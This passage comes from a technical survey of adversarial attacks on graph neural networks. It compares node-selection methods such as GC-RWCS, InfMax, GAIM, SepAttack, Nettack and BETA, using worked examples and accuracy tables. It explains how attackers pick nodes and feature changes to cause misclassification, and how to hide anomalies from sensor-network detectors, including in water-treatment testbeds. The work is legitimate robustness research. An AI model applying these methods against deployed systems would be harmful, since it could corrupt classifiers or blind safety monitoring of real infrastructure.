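| 0.5 | 2.14 | 6 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.29 | 6 | 3.89 | 9 |
| 2 | 8.57 | 6 | 7.79 | 10 |

When the strength rises from 0.5 to 2, the total change from P and Q quadruples, but the number of errors stays at six because the extra change goes to leaves that the model already misclassifies. At strength 0.5, however, P and Q are the better pair, because the model misclassifies a leaf only if both of its hubs push it. Whether an attacker should concentrate changes or spread them out depends on the strength of the changes.

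Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found a similar gap in white-box attacks that add and delete edges. On large graphs, cross-entropy often rose while accuracy did not fall. In an attack on Pubmed that could change 1% of the edges, much of the budget went to documents that the model had misclassified from the start. They argue that when an attack targets a whole graph, its loss should ignore nodes that are already wrong and favour correct ones with small margins. Restricting cross-entropy to correctly classified nodes made one greedy attack more than three times as strong, but it barely helped another kind of attack, in which nodes kept crossing back over the decision boundary. (Both papers analyse a "Carlini-Wagner" loss, but the version that Geisler and colleagues use counts only correctly classified nodes, while the version in the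 RWCS derivation counts only misclassified ones.)

An attacker in the strict black-box setting can't apply this advice directly, because it requires the model's predictions, but can at least avoid choosing nodes that affect the same targets.

### The greedy correction

Ma and colleagues' greedily corrected version, GC-RWCS, assumes that one well-placed node is enough to change a prediction. It works as follows:

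1. Compute $M^L$. In each row, replace the $l$ largest nonzero entries with 1 and everything else with 0. Row $j$ now lists the nodes that could each make the model misclassify node $j$.
2. Select the permitted node with the most 1s in its column.
3. Set every row with a 1 in that column to zero, on the assumption that the selected node has already made the model misclassify those targets.
4. Remove all nodes within $k$ steps of the selected node from the list of candidates, because close neighbours tend to affect the same targets. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

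The experiments use $L = 4$, $l = 30$ and $k = 1$. Apart from excluding neighbours, the method selects nodes by the same greedy procedure that picks seeds from reverse-reachable sets, treating each row as one set.

For the twelve-node graph with one step, every nonzero entry becomes 1, since no row has more than seven of them. P and Q each have seven 1s in their columns, R has four, leaf 1 has three and leaf 7 has two. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of P, it clears the rows of P and of leaves 1 to 6, and removes those leaves from the candidates. Q remains a candidate because it is two steps from P, but its score drops from seven to one. The algorithm therefore picks R, completing the pair that causes nine errors at strength 1. It would pick the same pair at strength 0.5, where the pair causes no errors.

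The theory behind the correction also requires strong perturbations. Ma and colleagues prove that the misclassification rate is approximately submodular, meaning it nearly has the diminishing returns that make greedy selection effective. The proof assumes that altering more nodes never corrects an error. It also assumes that, for any attack set, more than $r/(r+1)$ of the resulting errors could each be caused by altering just one node in the set, where $r$ is the attack budget. This threshold is over 96% for Cora's budget of 27 documents and over 99% for Pubmed's 197. Real attacks may well fall short of it, so the result supports trying a greedy method but doesn't guarantee that it will work well.

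In the Citeseer test, GC-RWCS raised the loss less than any other method but reduced accuracy the most once the perturbation was strong. The correction also moves the attack away from well-connected nodes. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) applied both scores to models that classify whole graphs. In COX2, a set of molecules, the atoms that RWCS picked had 3.18 neighbours on average, compared with 2.49 for GC-RWCS and 2.00 for random choice. The order was the same in the other three datasets.

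### Results on the citation networks

The main experiments compare the two scores with random choice and three centralities. The targets are a two-layer GCN and two seven-layer JK-Nets. One JK-Net concatenates each node's states from all layers, and the other takes the largest value of each entry across layers. For each dataset, Ma and colleagues drew 40 random splits into training, validation and test nodes. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the GCN and the concatenation JK-Net under the 10% cap.

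| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JK-Net | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Random choice | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| Degree | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| Betweenness | 79.7 | 60.5 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 | 70.1 | 61.5 | 80.3 | 71.3 |
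| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

The largest drop is on Cora, where GC-RWCS lowers the JK-Net's accuracy by 33.5 percentage points. Altering the features of 27 random documents in the same way lowers accuracy by 17.4 points, so about half of the drop would occur without careful selection. Choosing documents by degree lowers it by 25.5 points. GC-RWCS therefore beats the best simple centrality by about eight points on Cora and by just over one on Pubmed.

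The GCN is harder to damage, probably because its two layers limit how far each change can spread. On Cora, degree does as well as GC-RWCS under the 10% cap, and the two tie at 80.7% under the 30% cap. GC-RWCS is significantly better than every alternative in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and cap in the main results.

PageRank and uncorrected RWCS do surprisingly badly, especially under the stricter cap. The next table gives the accuracy of the same JK-Net under the 30% cap.

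| Nodes chosen by | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70.7 | 62.7 | 77.3 |
| Degree | 64.9 | 56.9 | 72.4 |
| Betweenness | 64.1 | 56.3 | 74.1 |
| PageRank | 79.6 | 70.2 | 79.3 |
| RWCS | 79.3 | 69.8 | 77.8 |
| GC-RWCS | 59.1 | 49.0 | 69.2 |

On all three datasets, choosing nodes at random does more damage than choosing them by PageRank or RWCS. This is probably because, with the hubs unavailable, these scores tend to be highest for nodes whose neighbours have almost no other connections. Changing such a node strongly affects a few neighbours and hardly anything else. The twelve-node graph shows the same effect if the attacker can't choose nodes with more than three neighbours. RWCS with one step then picks R and one of R's leaves. Even if every node the perturbation reaches is misclassified, this attack causes only four errors. A random permitted pair causes 4.7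 on average, and R with leaf 1, the pair GC-RWCS would choose, causes seven.

GC-RWCS also works against GAT, although the derivation assumes fixed weights. Under the 10% cap, it reduces GAT's accuracy on Cora from 87.8% to 58.1%, compared with 64.8% for betweenness. It is the best method in all nine combinations of dataset and cap that Ma and colleagues tried. The attacker doesn't need to know how many layers the target has, because changing the walk length from three to seven steps usually shifts accuracy by less than two points.

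Every method except random choice scores nodes from the graph alone, so it selects essentially the same attack set in each of the 40 trials, while the data split and the trained model change. The trials therefore show how consistently one set harms retrained models, but give little evidence of how the method would perform on other graphs.

The budget is also large for an attacker who is supposed to have only a few accounts. On a platform with 100 million users, 1% is a million accounts. The conference's review summary for the paper by Ma and colleagues questions whether an attacker could control that share of nodes and calls the experimental validation the work's main weakness.

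### How far the attack is black-box

Selecting nodes by RWCS or GC-RWCS does not require access to the model, but the second step of the attack did in these experiments. The features in the citation datasets have no known individual meaning, so Ma and colleagues could not choose $\epsilon$ from knowledge of the subject. They took the gradient of the attacked model's loss with respect to every feature and summed it over all nodes. They then kept the 2% of features with the largest totals, which is 28 of Cora's 1,433, and shifted each by $\lambda = 1$ in the direction that raised the loss. Computing this gradient requires both the trained parameters and the true labels.

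One reviewer of the paper by Ma and colleagues objected that the attack is therefore "not truly black-box". The paper replies that the attack uses very little of this information, only a short list of features and a direction for each, and that someone familiar with the task would usually know as much. That is plausible for a model that predicts income from age and occupation, but less so when the features are 28 words chosen from 1,433. The attack doesn't fit the usual, looser definitions of black-box either. *PEANUT* (2026), which attacks GNNs by adding nodes, describes black-box attackers who may see confidence scores or internal representations but not gradients. The 2020 experiments allow less access to predictions than this, but more use of gradients.

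All the selection methods use the same $\epsilon$, so the comparison between them is still fair in that respect. But the absolute drops in accuracy are probably larger than an attacker without gradients would achieve. The ranking of methods could also change, because a poorly chosen $\epsilon$ acts like a weaker perturbation, and in the twelve-node graph a weak perturbation does more damage at P and Q, the pair that plain RWCS picks.

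A smaller test by Ma and colleagues avoids the problem. They generated two scale-free networks of 3,000 nodes, gave each node ten features, and computed the labels from weighted sums of the features of each node and its neighbours. The attacker knew a couple of the features with large weights but nothing about the trained GCN. Under the 10% cap, GC-RWCS reduced accuracy on the first network from 83.6% to 74.0%, while degree reduced it to 77.9% and plain RWCS to 74.9%. On the second network, GC-RWCS reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 77.5%, and degree reduced it to 77.4%. Across the six combinations of network and cap, GC-RWCS did best in four and degree in two, and the best method never led the next best by more than 1.5 points. The attack works without access to the model, but in this test the choice between GC-RWCS and a simple centrality mattered much less than on the citation networks with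 JK-Nets.

In their 2021 follow-up, Ma and colleagues replaced the attacked model's gradients with those of 20 GCNs trained separately on other splits of the same data. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the model, but still needs enough labelled nodes to train substitutes.

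## Choosing the set that causes the most misclassifications

RWCS measures how far an attack moves the model's outputs, but the attacker wants wrong predictions. GC-RWCS counts changed predictions, assuming that a single well-placed node is enough to change each one. In 2021 Ma and colleagues assumed more generally that each node has its own threshold, and that the model misclassifies the node once the combined influence of all the altered nodes exceeds it. This makes the attack a form of influence maximization, and the attacker can use the theory of diminishing returns to determine when greedy selection is reliable.

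### From margins to thresholds

The argument keeps two assumptions from RWCS. The attacker adds the same vector $\epsilon$ to every node in the attack set $S$, and the model responds as it would on average if every ReLU route were open with the same probability. Write

$$x_j(S) = \sum_{i \in S} (M^L)_{ji}$$

for the total influence of the attack set on node $j$. The attack then adds $x_j(S)\, v$ to node $j$'s logits, where $v = \rho\, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} \epsilon$ has one entry per class.

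Suppose there are two classes. Let $m_j$ be node $j$'s margin before the attack, and let $e_j$ be the amount by which one unit of influence reduces it, which is the wrong class's entry in $v$ minus the correct class's. The margin after the attack is $m_j - e_j\, x_j(S)$. If $e_j$ is positive, the model misclassifies node $j$ when

$$x_j(S) > \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{m_j}{e_j}$$

The threshold is the margin divided by the perturbation's effect. If leaf 1 has a margin of 1.2 and the effect is 4, its threshold is 0.3. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the effect, which doubles the threshold to 0.6. A node that the model already misclassifies has a negative margin, so its threshold is negative and it counts as an error whatever the attacker selects. With more than two classes, each wrong class that the perturbation favours over the correct one has its own ratio, and the smallest ratio is the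 threshold.

The formula also shows that using the same vector $v$ for every node pushes all predictions towards the same class. For documents that belong to that class, $e_j$ is negative, so the attack makes the model more confident in the correct answer and may correct some existing errors. Pubmed has only three classes, so a large share of its documents could be safe for this reason. A GCN with ReLUs responds less uniformly, but the threshold argument relies on extra influence never correcting an error.

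### One round of spreading

Because each node has a threshold, this problem is a case of the linear threshold model. Ma and colleagues represent it with a bipartite graph in which every node appears twice, on the left as a possible source and on the right as a target. The edge from source $i$ to target $j$ has weight $(M^L)_{ji}$. A target is misclassified once the weights from the selected sources add up to more than its threshold. With averaging layers, the weights of the edges into each target sum to 1.

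The effect stops after one round, unlike the spread of a rumour. A misclassified node doesn't pass its error on to others, because the weights already include everything the $L$ layers carry from one node to another.

Finding the best attack set is still NP-hard. The proof uses Set Cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether $r$ of some given subsets cover every element of a larger set. Each subset becomes a source, each element becomes a target, and an arrow runs from each subset to every element it contains. The thresholds are low enough that one arrow from a chosen source flips a target, meaning the model misclassifies it. Then $r$ sources can flip every target exactly when $r$ subsets cover every element, so an efficient algorithm for the attack would also solve Set Cover efficiently.

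With fixed thresholds, a greedy algorithm can choose a set much worse than the best one. Suppose every node in the twelve-node graph has a threshold of 0.6 and the model has one averaging layer. P's influence on each of its leaves is 1/3. No single influence in the graph exceeds 1/2, so no node can flip anything alone. But P and Q together have an influence of 2/3 on each of leaves 1 to 6 and flip all six.

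The greedy algorithm has no basis for its first choice. It finds the best pair if it happens to start with P or Q, but ends with a single error if it starts with any of the other ten nodes. If it starts with R, for example, it can do no better than add one of R's leaves, which flips only that leaf.

### Why random thresholds help

An attacker without access to the model doesn't know the margins, so it makes sense to treat the thresholds as random. Let $F_j(x)$ be the probability that node $j$'s threshold is below $x$. The expected number of errors is

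$$\sum_j F_j\big(x_j(S)\big)$$

Ma and colleagues prove that this quantity is submodular if every $F_j$ is concave for positive $x$, meaning that its slope never increases. Adding node $i$ to the attack set raises the influence on node $j$ by $(M^L)_{ji}$, whichever nodes the set already contains. Adding it to a larger set starts from a higher level of influence, where the curve is no steeper, so it raises the probability of an error by no more than it would for a smaller set. Summing over all targets preserves this property. Negative values of $x$ don't matter because influence is never negative. Adding a node also never lowers the expected number of errors, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

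In terms of thresholds, concavity means that a low positive threshold is always at least as likely as a higher one. A fixed threshold of 0.6 violates this, because the probability of an error jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. Making thresholds random is not enough to fix this. Suppose they follow a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. R alone then flips 0.48 nodes on average, more than any other single node, so the greedy algorithm selects it. The best second choice is one of R's leaves, and the pair flips about 1.5 nodes on average, whereas P and Q together would flip 4.5.

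Whether the condition holds depends on how a node's thresholds vary across trained models. A node satisfies it exactly only if a histogram of those thresholds never rises to the right of zero. A document that nearly every model classifies by a wide margin could fail, because its thresholds would cluster around some positive value. A stronger perturbation divides every threshold by a larger number, which moves the cluster closer to zero. The condition then fails only at very low levels of influence, and altering one node may be enough to exceed them.

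Ma and colleagues don't specify how the thresholds of neighbouring nodes depend on each other. This dependence affects how predictable the attack is, but not the expected number of errors, since expectations add up whether or not the thresholds are independent. If neighbours tend to have high or low thresholds together, an attack concentrated on one neighbourhood may cause one trained model to misclassify most of the nodes there and another to misclassify almost none.

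### InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm

To use the greedy algorithm, the attacker has to assume a particular distribution. InfMax-Unif assumes that thresholds are uniform between 0 and some number $a$, so the probability of an error rises in a straight line and reaches 1 when the influence reaches $a$. Maximizing the expected number of errors is then the same as maximizing

$$\sum_j \min\big(x_j(S),\, a\big)$$

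Influence on a target counts in full toward the score up to $a$, and any excess adds nothing. The table lists this score for the twelve-node graph with one averaging layer.

| Value of $a$ | P alone | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.94 | 2.09 | 3.09 |
| 0.6 | 2.14 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1 or more | 2.14 | 4.29 | 3.89 |

When $a$ is 0.3, P already exceeds the cap on all six of its leaves. Including Q adds only the effect of Q's change on Q itself, so the greedy algorithm picks R. Dividing the scores by 0.3 gives 7.0 expected errors for the pair P and Q, and 10.3 for P and R. The two pairs are almost tied at $a = 0.6$, and P and Q causes more expected errors at any higher value. The attacker's guess about $a$ therefore determines whether the attack concentrates on a few targets or spreads out.

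RWCS is the limiting case in which $a$ grows without bound and the cap disappears. Since the weights on each target sum to 1, the cap already has no effect at $a = 1$. Kempe and colleagues used the threshold distribution with $a = 1$, so picking the nodes with the highest RWCS solves their problem exactly when the process lasts one round. The poor results of plain RWCS on the citation networks suggest that the thresholds in those experiments were usually much lower.

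At the other extreme, a very small $a$ makes the score proportional to the number of nodes the attack reaches at all. GC-RWCS does something similar, but it keeps only the largest entries in each row and excludes the neighbours of nodes it has selected. The new theory therefore helps explain why GC-RWCS works. It also assumes a weaker condition on the thresholds than the earlier requirement that single nodes could cause nearly all the errors.

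InfMax-Norm replaces the straight line and hard cap with the smooth cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution, whose spread $\sigma$ plays the role of $a$. This function is concave only above its mean, so the guarantee requires a mean of zero or less. Taken literally, such a curve would imply that the model misclassifies at least half of the nodes before any attack, far more than an ordinary GCN does on the citation networks. The curve is better understood as a softer way to give less weight to influence on targets that already receive a lot.

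Ma and colleagues report that their attacks outperform the baselines they tested, but the advantage over GC-RWCS seems to be small. When Yang and colleagues reran GC-RWCS and both InfMax methods on the citation networks, the resulting accuracies were within two percentage points of each other for every model. The small gap is unsurprising because GC-RWCS already avoids selecting nodes that affect the same targets, which is the main advantage of the capped score over RWCS.

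### Choosing nodes and feature changes together

The 20 substitute GCNs that Ma and colleagues trained to find $\epsilon$ also contain information about which nodes are close to a decision boundary, but InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm do not use this information to select nodes. Yang and colleagues use this kind of information in GAIM, which also gives each altered node its own feature changes.

GAIM's surrogate is a GCN without ReLUs, so its logits are $\hat{A}^L X W$, with all the layers' weights combined in $W$. Consider a candidate node $i$ and a neighbour $j$ that the surrogate assigns to class $\hat{c}$. Changing feature $d$ of node $i$ by $\epsilon_d$ raises node $j$'s logit for another class $c$, relative to its logit for $\hat{c}$, by

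$$\alpha_{ij}\,(w_{dc} - w_{d\hat{c}})\,\epsilon_d$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight between the two nodes in $\hat{A}^L$ and $w_{dc}$ is an entry of $W$. The gains from different features simply add up. The best attack therefore moves each feature as far as its limits allow in the helpful direction, then keeps only the changes with the largest gains, up to the feature budget. This is a linear programming problem that needs nothing more than sorting.

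Take a document described by four words, of which the attacker may change two.

| Word | In the document? | Weight for $c$ minus weight for $\hat{c}$ | Best change | Gain before multiplying by $\alpha_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 3 | Add it | 3 |
| Second | Yes | −2 | Remove it | 2 |
| Third | No | 1 | Add it | 1 |
| Fourth | Yes | 2 | None | 0 |

The attacker adds the first word and removes the second, for a total of 5. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1/3, the gap between the two logits shrinks by about 1.7. This flips the prediction for a neighbour whose gap was 1.5 but not for one whose gap was 2. The features also remain 0 or 1, which the earlier attacks did not ensure.

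GAIM combines these calculations into an attack as follows:

1. Remove all nodes above the degree cap from the list of candidates.
2. For each candidate and each possible wrong class, find the neighbours that the candidate could flip to that class and the feature changes that would do so.
3. Score the candidate by the number of neighbours it could flip to a single class. Once a neighbour has counted towards one candidate's score, don't count it again for another.
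4. Give each candidate one set of feature changes, made up of the changes that its neighbours most often call for.
5. Select the candidates with the highest scores until the node budget runs out.

Yang and colleagues found that combining the changes in step 4 rarely loses much of their effect, because the changes for different neighbours are very similar. In the formula, the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplies every feature's gain equally, so it affects whether a neighbour flips but not which features are best to change. The best changes are therefore exactly the same for two neighbours with the same current class, and in citation networks most of a document's neighbours share a class.

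The score still counts only neighbours that a candidate could flip alone. If the budget for feature changes is so small that no single node can flip anything, every candidate scores zero, even if pairs such as P and Q could flip several targets together. GAIM resembles GC-RWCS in this respect, but it uses a trained surrogate where GC-RWCS assumes that the largest walk probabilities are enough.

### Results for GAIM

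Yang and colleagues attacked two-layer versions of a GCN, a JK-Net and a GAT on the three citation networks and two larger graphs, Flickr (89,250 nodes) and Reddit (232,965 nodes). The attack could alter 1% of the nodes and 2% of each altered node's features in the citation networks, and 0.1% of the nodes and 5% of each altered node's features in the larger graphs. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 20 trials when the attack cannot choose the 10% of nodes with the highest degrees.

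| Model and attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 86.3 | 74.9 | 85.0 | 51.9 | 94.1 |
| GCN, degree | 80.0 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 47.0 | 93.7 |
| GCN, GAIM | 67.6 | 57.1 | 61.1 | 44.5 | 73.1 |
| JK-Net, no attack | 88.0 | 75.9 | 86.1 | 51.0 | 94.5 |
| JK-Net, degree | 72.3 | 61.6 | 66.1 | 46.0 | 94.1 |
| JK-Net, GAIM | 64.6 | 51.1 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 75.0 |
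| GAT, no attack | 85.0 | 74.6 | 85.1 | 52.3 | 93.4 |
| GAT, degree | 64.1 | 61.6 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 33.1 |
| GAT, GAIM | 61.2 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 40.5 | 16.4 |

GAIM lowers accuracy more than every other method in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception is GAT on Cora, where InfMax-Unif reduces accuracy to 52.7%. Averaged over the three models, GAIM lowers accuracy by 22 percentage points on Cora, 20 on Citeseer and 32 on Pubmed. The paper's text gives 13 points for Pubmed, which doesn't match its table. GAIM's surrogate is a linear GCN, but the attack also works on GATs and JK-Nets, so it transfers reasonably well between architectures.

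These comparisons don't isolate the choice of nodes, because GAIM tailors the feature changes to each node while the other methods all apply one shared set. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects in an ablation that made GAIM use shared changes as well. The GCN's accuracy on Cora was then 77.7%, compared with 67.4% for the full method in the same test and 80.0% for degree in the main one. Node selection therefore accounts for only about two points of GAIM's roughly 13-point advantage over degree in this case, and better feature changes account for the rest. For the JK-Net on Citeseer, accuracy was 57.4% with shared changes, 51.3% with the full method and 61.6% with degree, so node selection accounts for about four of ten points.

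The ablation also tested the rule that a candidate must flip all its neighbours to the same class. Without this rule, the attack was weaker: JK-Net's accuracy on Citeseer was 55.9%, nearly five points higher than with the full method. A node has only one set of features to alter, and changes that push one neighbour towards one topic may do little to push another towards a different one.

On Reddit, GAIM lowers the accuracy of the GCN and the JK-Net by about 20 points, while no other method lowers either by more than 2.3. The GAT loses 77 points under GAIM, but altering random nodes also reduces its accuracy from 93.4% to 44.5%, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 points between trials. Reddit's features have no natural limits, so Yang and colleagues let each altered value range between the lowest and highest values in the dataset. They suggest that this wide range explains much of the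 damage. The GAT may be especially exposed because extreme values can also raise the attention weights on the altered node.

Yang and colleagues also varied the two budgets for attacks on the GCN. Accuracy kept falling as they altered more nodes, but altering more features per node stopped reducing it after a point. This is consistent with the sorting step, which uses the most effective features first. The result also suggests that an attacker who controls a fixed number of accounts can't compensate by changing each one more heavily.

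A variant of GAIM attacks particular classes, either by lowering the model's accuracy on documents of one class or by trying to make the model assign as many documents as possible to a chosen class. The second aim proved harder, because any wrong label counts as a success for the first. For each aim, Yang and colleagues report results for the three classes on which the attack worked best, so the results don't show how well it would work on a class the attacker picks in advance.

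### Computing the scores on large graphs

Yang and colleagues left RWCS, GC-RWCS and the two InfMax methods out of the Flickr and Reddit tests because they require too much computation. That reason holds for GC-RWCS and the InfMax methods, which need individual entries of $M^L$. For Reddit, that matrix has 54 billion entries, many of which become nonzero after a few steps. But RWCS needs only the column sums. For four steps, these can be computed by multiplying a row of ones by $M$ four times, and each multiplication takes one pass over the edges.

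Sampling could reduce the computation for the other methods too. The expected number of errors is a sum over targets, so the attacker can estimate it from a random sample of targets, using only their rows of $M^L$. Reverse-reachable sets use the same idea to make influence maximization fast on social networks. *Maximizing Malicious Influence in Node Injection Attack* (2024) uses a related reverse sampling method in an attack that adds new nodes. The method accounts for how susceptible each target is and uses the samples to choose which existing nodes to connect the new ones to.

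### Large changes and many errors

Mafi and colleagues return to the size of the output change in their 2026 attack, SepAttack, and solve that problem exactly for a GCN without ReLUs. The attacker may alter every node but has a limited budget $\gamma$ for the sum of the squared changes. The aim is to maximize the largest singular value of $\hat{A}^L\, \Delta X\, W$, a measure of how strongly the outputs change. An optimal attack is

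$$\Delta X^\star = \sqrt{\gamma}\; u\, w_1^{\top}, \qquad u_i = \sqrt{\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}}$$

The vector $w_1$ is the combination of features that $W$ amplifies most. Every node's features change in this direction, by an amount proportional to the square root of $d_i$. Mafi and colleagues call this a separation principle, because the graph alone determines how much to change each node and the weights alone determine which features to change.

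Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ never makes a pattern of changes across the nodes larger. In a connected graph with self-loops, it shrinks every pattern except the one in which each node's change is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$, which keeps its full size through any number of layers. Putting the whole budget into that pattern, and into the feature direction that the weights amplify most, therefore gives the largest possible output.

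This supports choosing nodes by degree, but only for an attacker who wants large changes. The measure grows with the square of each change, so it is larger when the selected nodes affect the same targets. Suppose the attacker makes the same unit change to each selected node in the twelve-node graph, and the model has one layer with the standard GCN weights. The squared output change is 0.31 for P alone and 1.18 for P and Q, so the second hub adds almost three times as much as the first. For P and R, it is only 0.74. The threshold argument supports the opposite choice when thresholds are low.

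The twelve-node graph also shows that the measure depends little on how many nodes are affected. Since the graph has two separate pieces, the attacker could put the whole budget on R and its three leaves, in proportion to $\sqrt{d_i}$, and achieve the same optimal value as by spreading it over all twelve nodes. The attack on R and its leaves can cause at most four errors.

Experiments confirm that the two goals differ. On Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 documents and continuous features, SepAttack lowered a GCN's accuracy by 57.4 percentage points. A gradient attack that takes 40 steps to increase the classification loss lowered accuracy by 76.2 points. On Pubmed, the drops were 43.7 and 64.1 points. SepAttack did better on three small networks of university web pages, where links mostly join pages of different classes. Its average misclassification rates there were 6.5 to 11.9 points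 higher than those of the best gradient method. The gradient attacks' results also varied more between runs on two of the three networks.

When the attacker controls only some nodes, Mafi and colleagues keep the same proportions among those nodes. They found this works better than equal changes or randomly chosen nodes, but they don't claim it is optimal. The formula only divides a budget among nodes the attacker already controls, so it doesn't determine which nodes to control.

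SepAttack needs the trained weights to find $w_1$, so it is a white-box attack. An attacker without them could try a surrogate model's weights. On Cora-ML and Pubmed, changes designed for one GCN did 97% to 104% as much damage to four other architectures. On graphs with binary features, the figure dropped to between 21% and 69%. The degree part of the attack is the same for every model, so the drop comes from feature directions that the models don't share.

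## Reaching a chosen target and attaching new nodes

An attacker may want to change the prediction for one node it cannot alter. Influence on that target then matters more than total influence. In the twelve-node graph, P and R have almost the same total influence after two averaging layers, but P has no effect on leaf 7 and R has none on leaf 1.

Other attackers can't alter existing nodes, so they add new ones and must choose which existing nodes to connect them to.

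### Influence on one target

RWCS sums a node's column of the influence matrix to measure that node's effect on all the others. For a fixed target $t$, the attacker needs row $t$ instead. In a GCN without ReLUs, entry $(t,i)$ of $\hat{A}^L$ is the weight that a change to node $i$'s features has in the target's output. The table gives these weights for three targets in the twelve-node graph, with two layers and the standard GCN weights.

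| Target | Its own features | Most influential other node | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.306 | Q, 0.286 | Each of leaves 1 to 6, 0.104 |
| Leaf 1 | 0.206 | P or Q, 0.104 | Each of leaves 2 to 6, 0.095 |
| Leaf 7 | 0.375 | R, 0.265 | Leaf 8 or 9, 0.125 |

The best node to alter may not be a neighbour of the target. Q has no edge to P, but it influences P almost three times as much as any leaf does.

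Zügner and colleagues introduced indirect attacks of this kind in 2018 with Nettack. The attacker can change only the features of nodes it controls and edges that touch at least one of those nodes. Nettack chooses the changes using a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without ReLUs. It scores each word change as GAIM later did, multiplying the altered node's influence on the target by how strongly the word favours a wrong class over the current one. Edge changes are harder to score because they alter $\hat{A}^2$, but Nettack updates each entry with a short formula instead of recomputing the matrix. At each step it makes the highest-scoring permitted change, until the budget runs out. It rules out conspicuous changes, such as adding a word that seldom appears alongside the words already in the document. In the main tests, the final model was then trained on the altered graph.

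The tests used Cora-ML, Citeseer and a network of 1,222 political blogs. Each run had 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and the other 20 were chosen at random. For indirect attacks, the attacker controlled five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. Jin and colleagues note in their review that these attacks lowered performance less than direct ones with the same budget. This is unsurprising, since in the twelve-node graph each target's own features influence it more than any other node's do. A direct attack can also connect the target to any other node.

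Some of the gap may come from poor placement. Five random neighbours of P would all be leaves, with a total influence of 0.52 on P. Replacing one of them with Q would raise the total to 0.70. The 2018 experiments therefore measure what an attacker can do with arbitrary nearby nodes, and the best five may do much better.

### Choosing sensors around a protected one

Xaviar and Ardakanian choose which nodes to compromise in their attack, BETA, which targets systems that detect anomalies in sensor networks. They assume that the most critical sensor is too well protected to tamper with, that the attacker can't change the graph, and that compromising each additional sensor takes considerable resources. The attacker wants to hide a real anomaly at the critical sensor or cause a false alarm there.

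One of the two detectors they attack is the Graph Deviation Network (GDN). It learns which sensors behave alike, connects each sensor to the most similar ones, and uses a graph attention layer to forecast every sensor's next reading. GDN flags a sensor as anomalous when its reading is too far from the forecast. The other detector, TopoGDN, extends GDN to capture patterns over several time scales and more of the graph's structure.

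The attacker knows the graph and can query the detector, but doesn't know its parameters. BETA works in four steps:

1. Train a surrogate to reproduce the detector's verdicts on the target.
2. Apply an explanation method, GAFExplainer, to the surrogate. It finds a small set of edges that is enough to nearly reproduce the surrogate's prediction for the target. The sensors at the ends of these edges are the candidates.
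3. If there are more candidates than the budget allows, keep those with the highest eigenvector centrality.
4. Use the surrogate's gradients to adjust the readings of the chosen sensors within a small limit.

In the main tests, the budget is five sensors. Readings are on a scale from 0 to 1, and each can change by at most 0.1. The three datasets are SJVAir (41 air-quality sensors in Fresno, California), SWaT (51 sensors and actuators in a water-treatment testbed) and WADI (127 in a water-distribution testbed). The anomalies in SJVAir are artificial bursts of noise.

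BETA lowered the F1 score by an average of 50 percentage points for GDN and 36 for TopoGDN. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies that the detector catches. The table shows a more direct measure, the percentage of verdicts on the target that were still correct.

| Sensors chosen by | Readings changed by | GDN, SJVAir | GDN, SWaT | GDN, WADI | TopoGDN, SJVAir | TopoGDN, SWaT | TopoGDN, WADI |
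|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | 85.7 | 83.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 89.3 | 98.5 |
| Random choice | Random values | 74.9 | 72.6 | 88.2 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 96.5 |
| Nettack | Nettack | 65.6 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 78.4 | 93.6 |
| Nettack | BETA | 61.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 91.4 |
| BETA | Nettack | 38.5 | 44.3 | 72.8 | 58.0 | 65.3 | 79.6 |
| BETA | BETA | 30.3 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 45.5 | 64.2 | 73.9 |

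The last four rows separate the choice of sensors from the choice of readings. Switching from Nettack's sensors to BETA's, with the method of changing the readings held fixed, lowers accuracy on the target by about 15 points on average. Switching the method of changing the readings, with the sensors held fixed, lowers it by about 5. (Nettack here ranks the target's neighbours by their estimated effect on its classification, so it is a stronger baseline than the five random nodes of 2018.)

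The comparison with random sensors is harder to interpret because that baseline also replaces the sensors' readings with random values from the full range, a much larger change than BETA is allowed to make. On SJVAir, the baseline cuts GDN's F1 score from 0.98 to 0.37, while BETA cuts it to 0.28.

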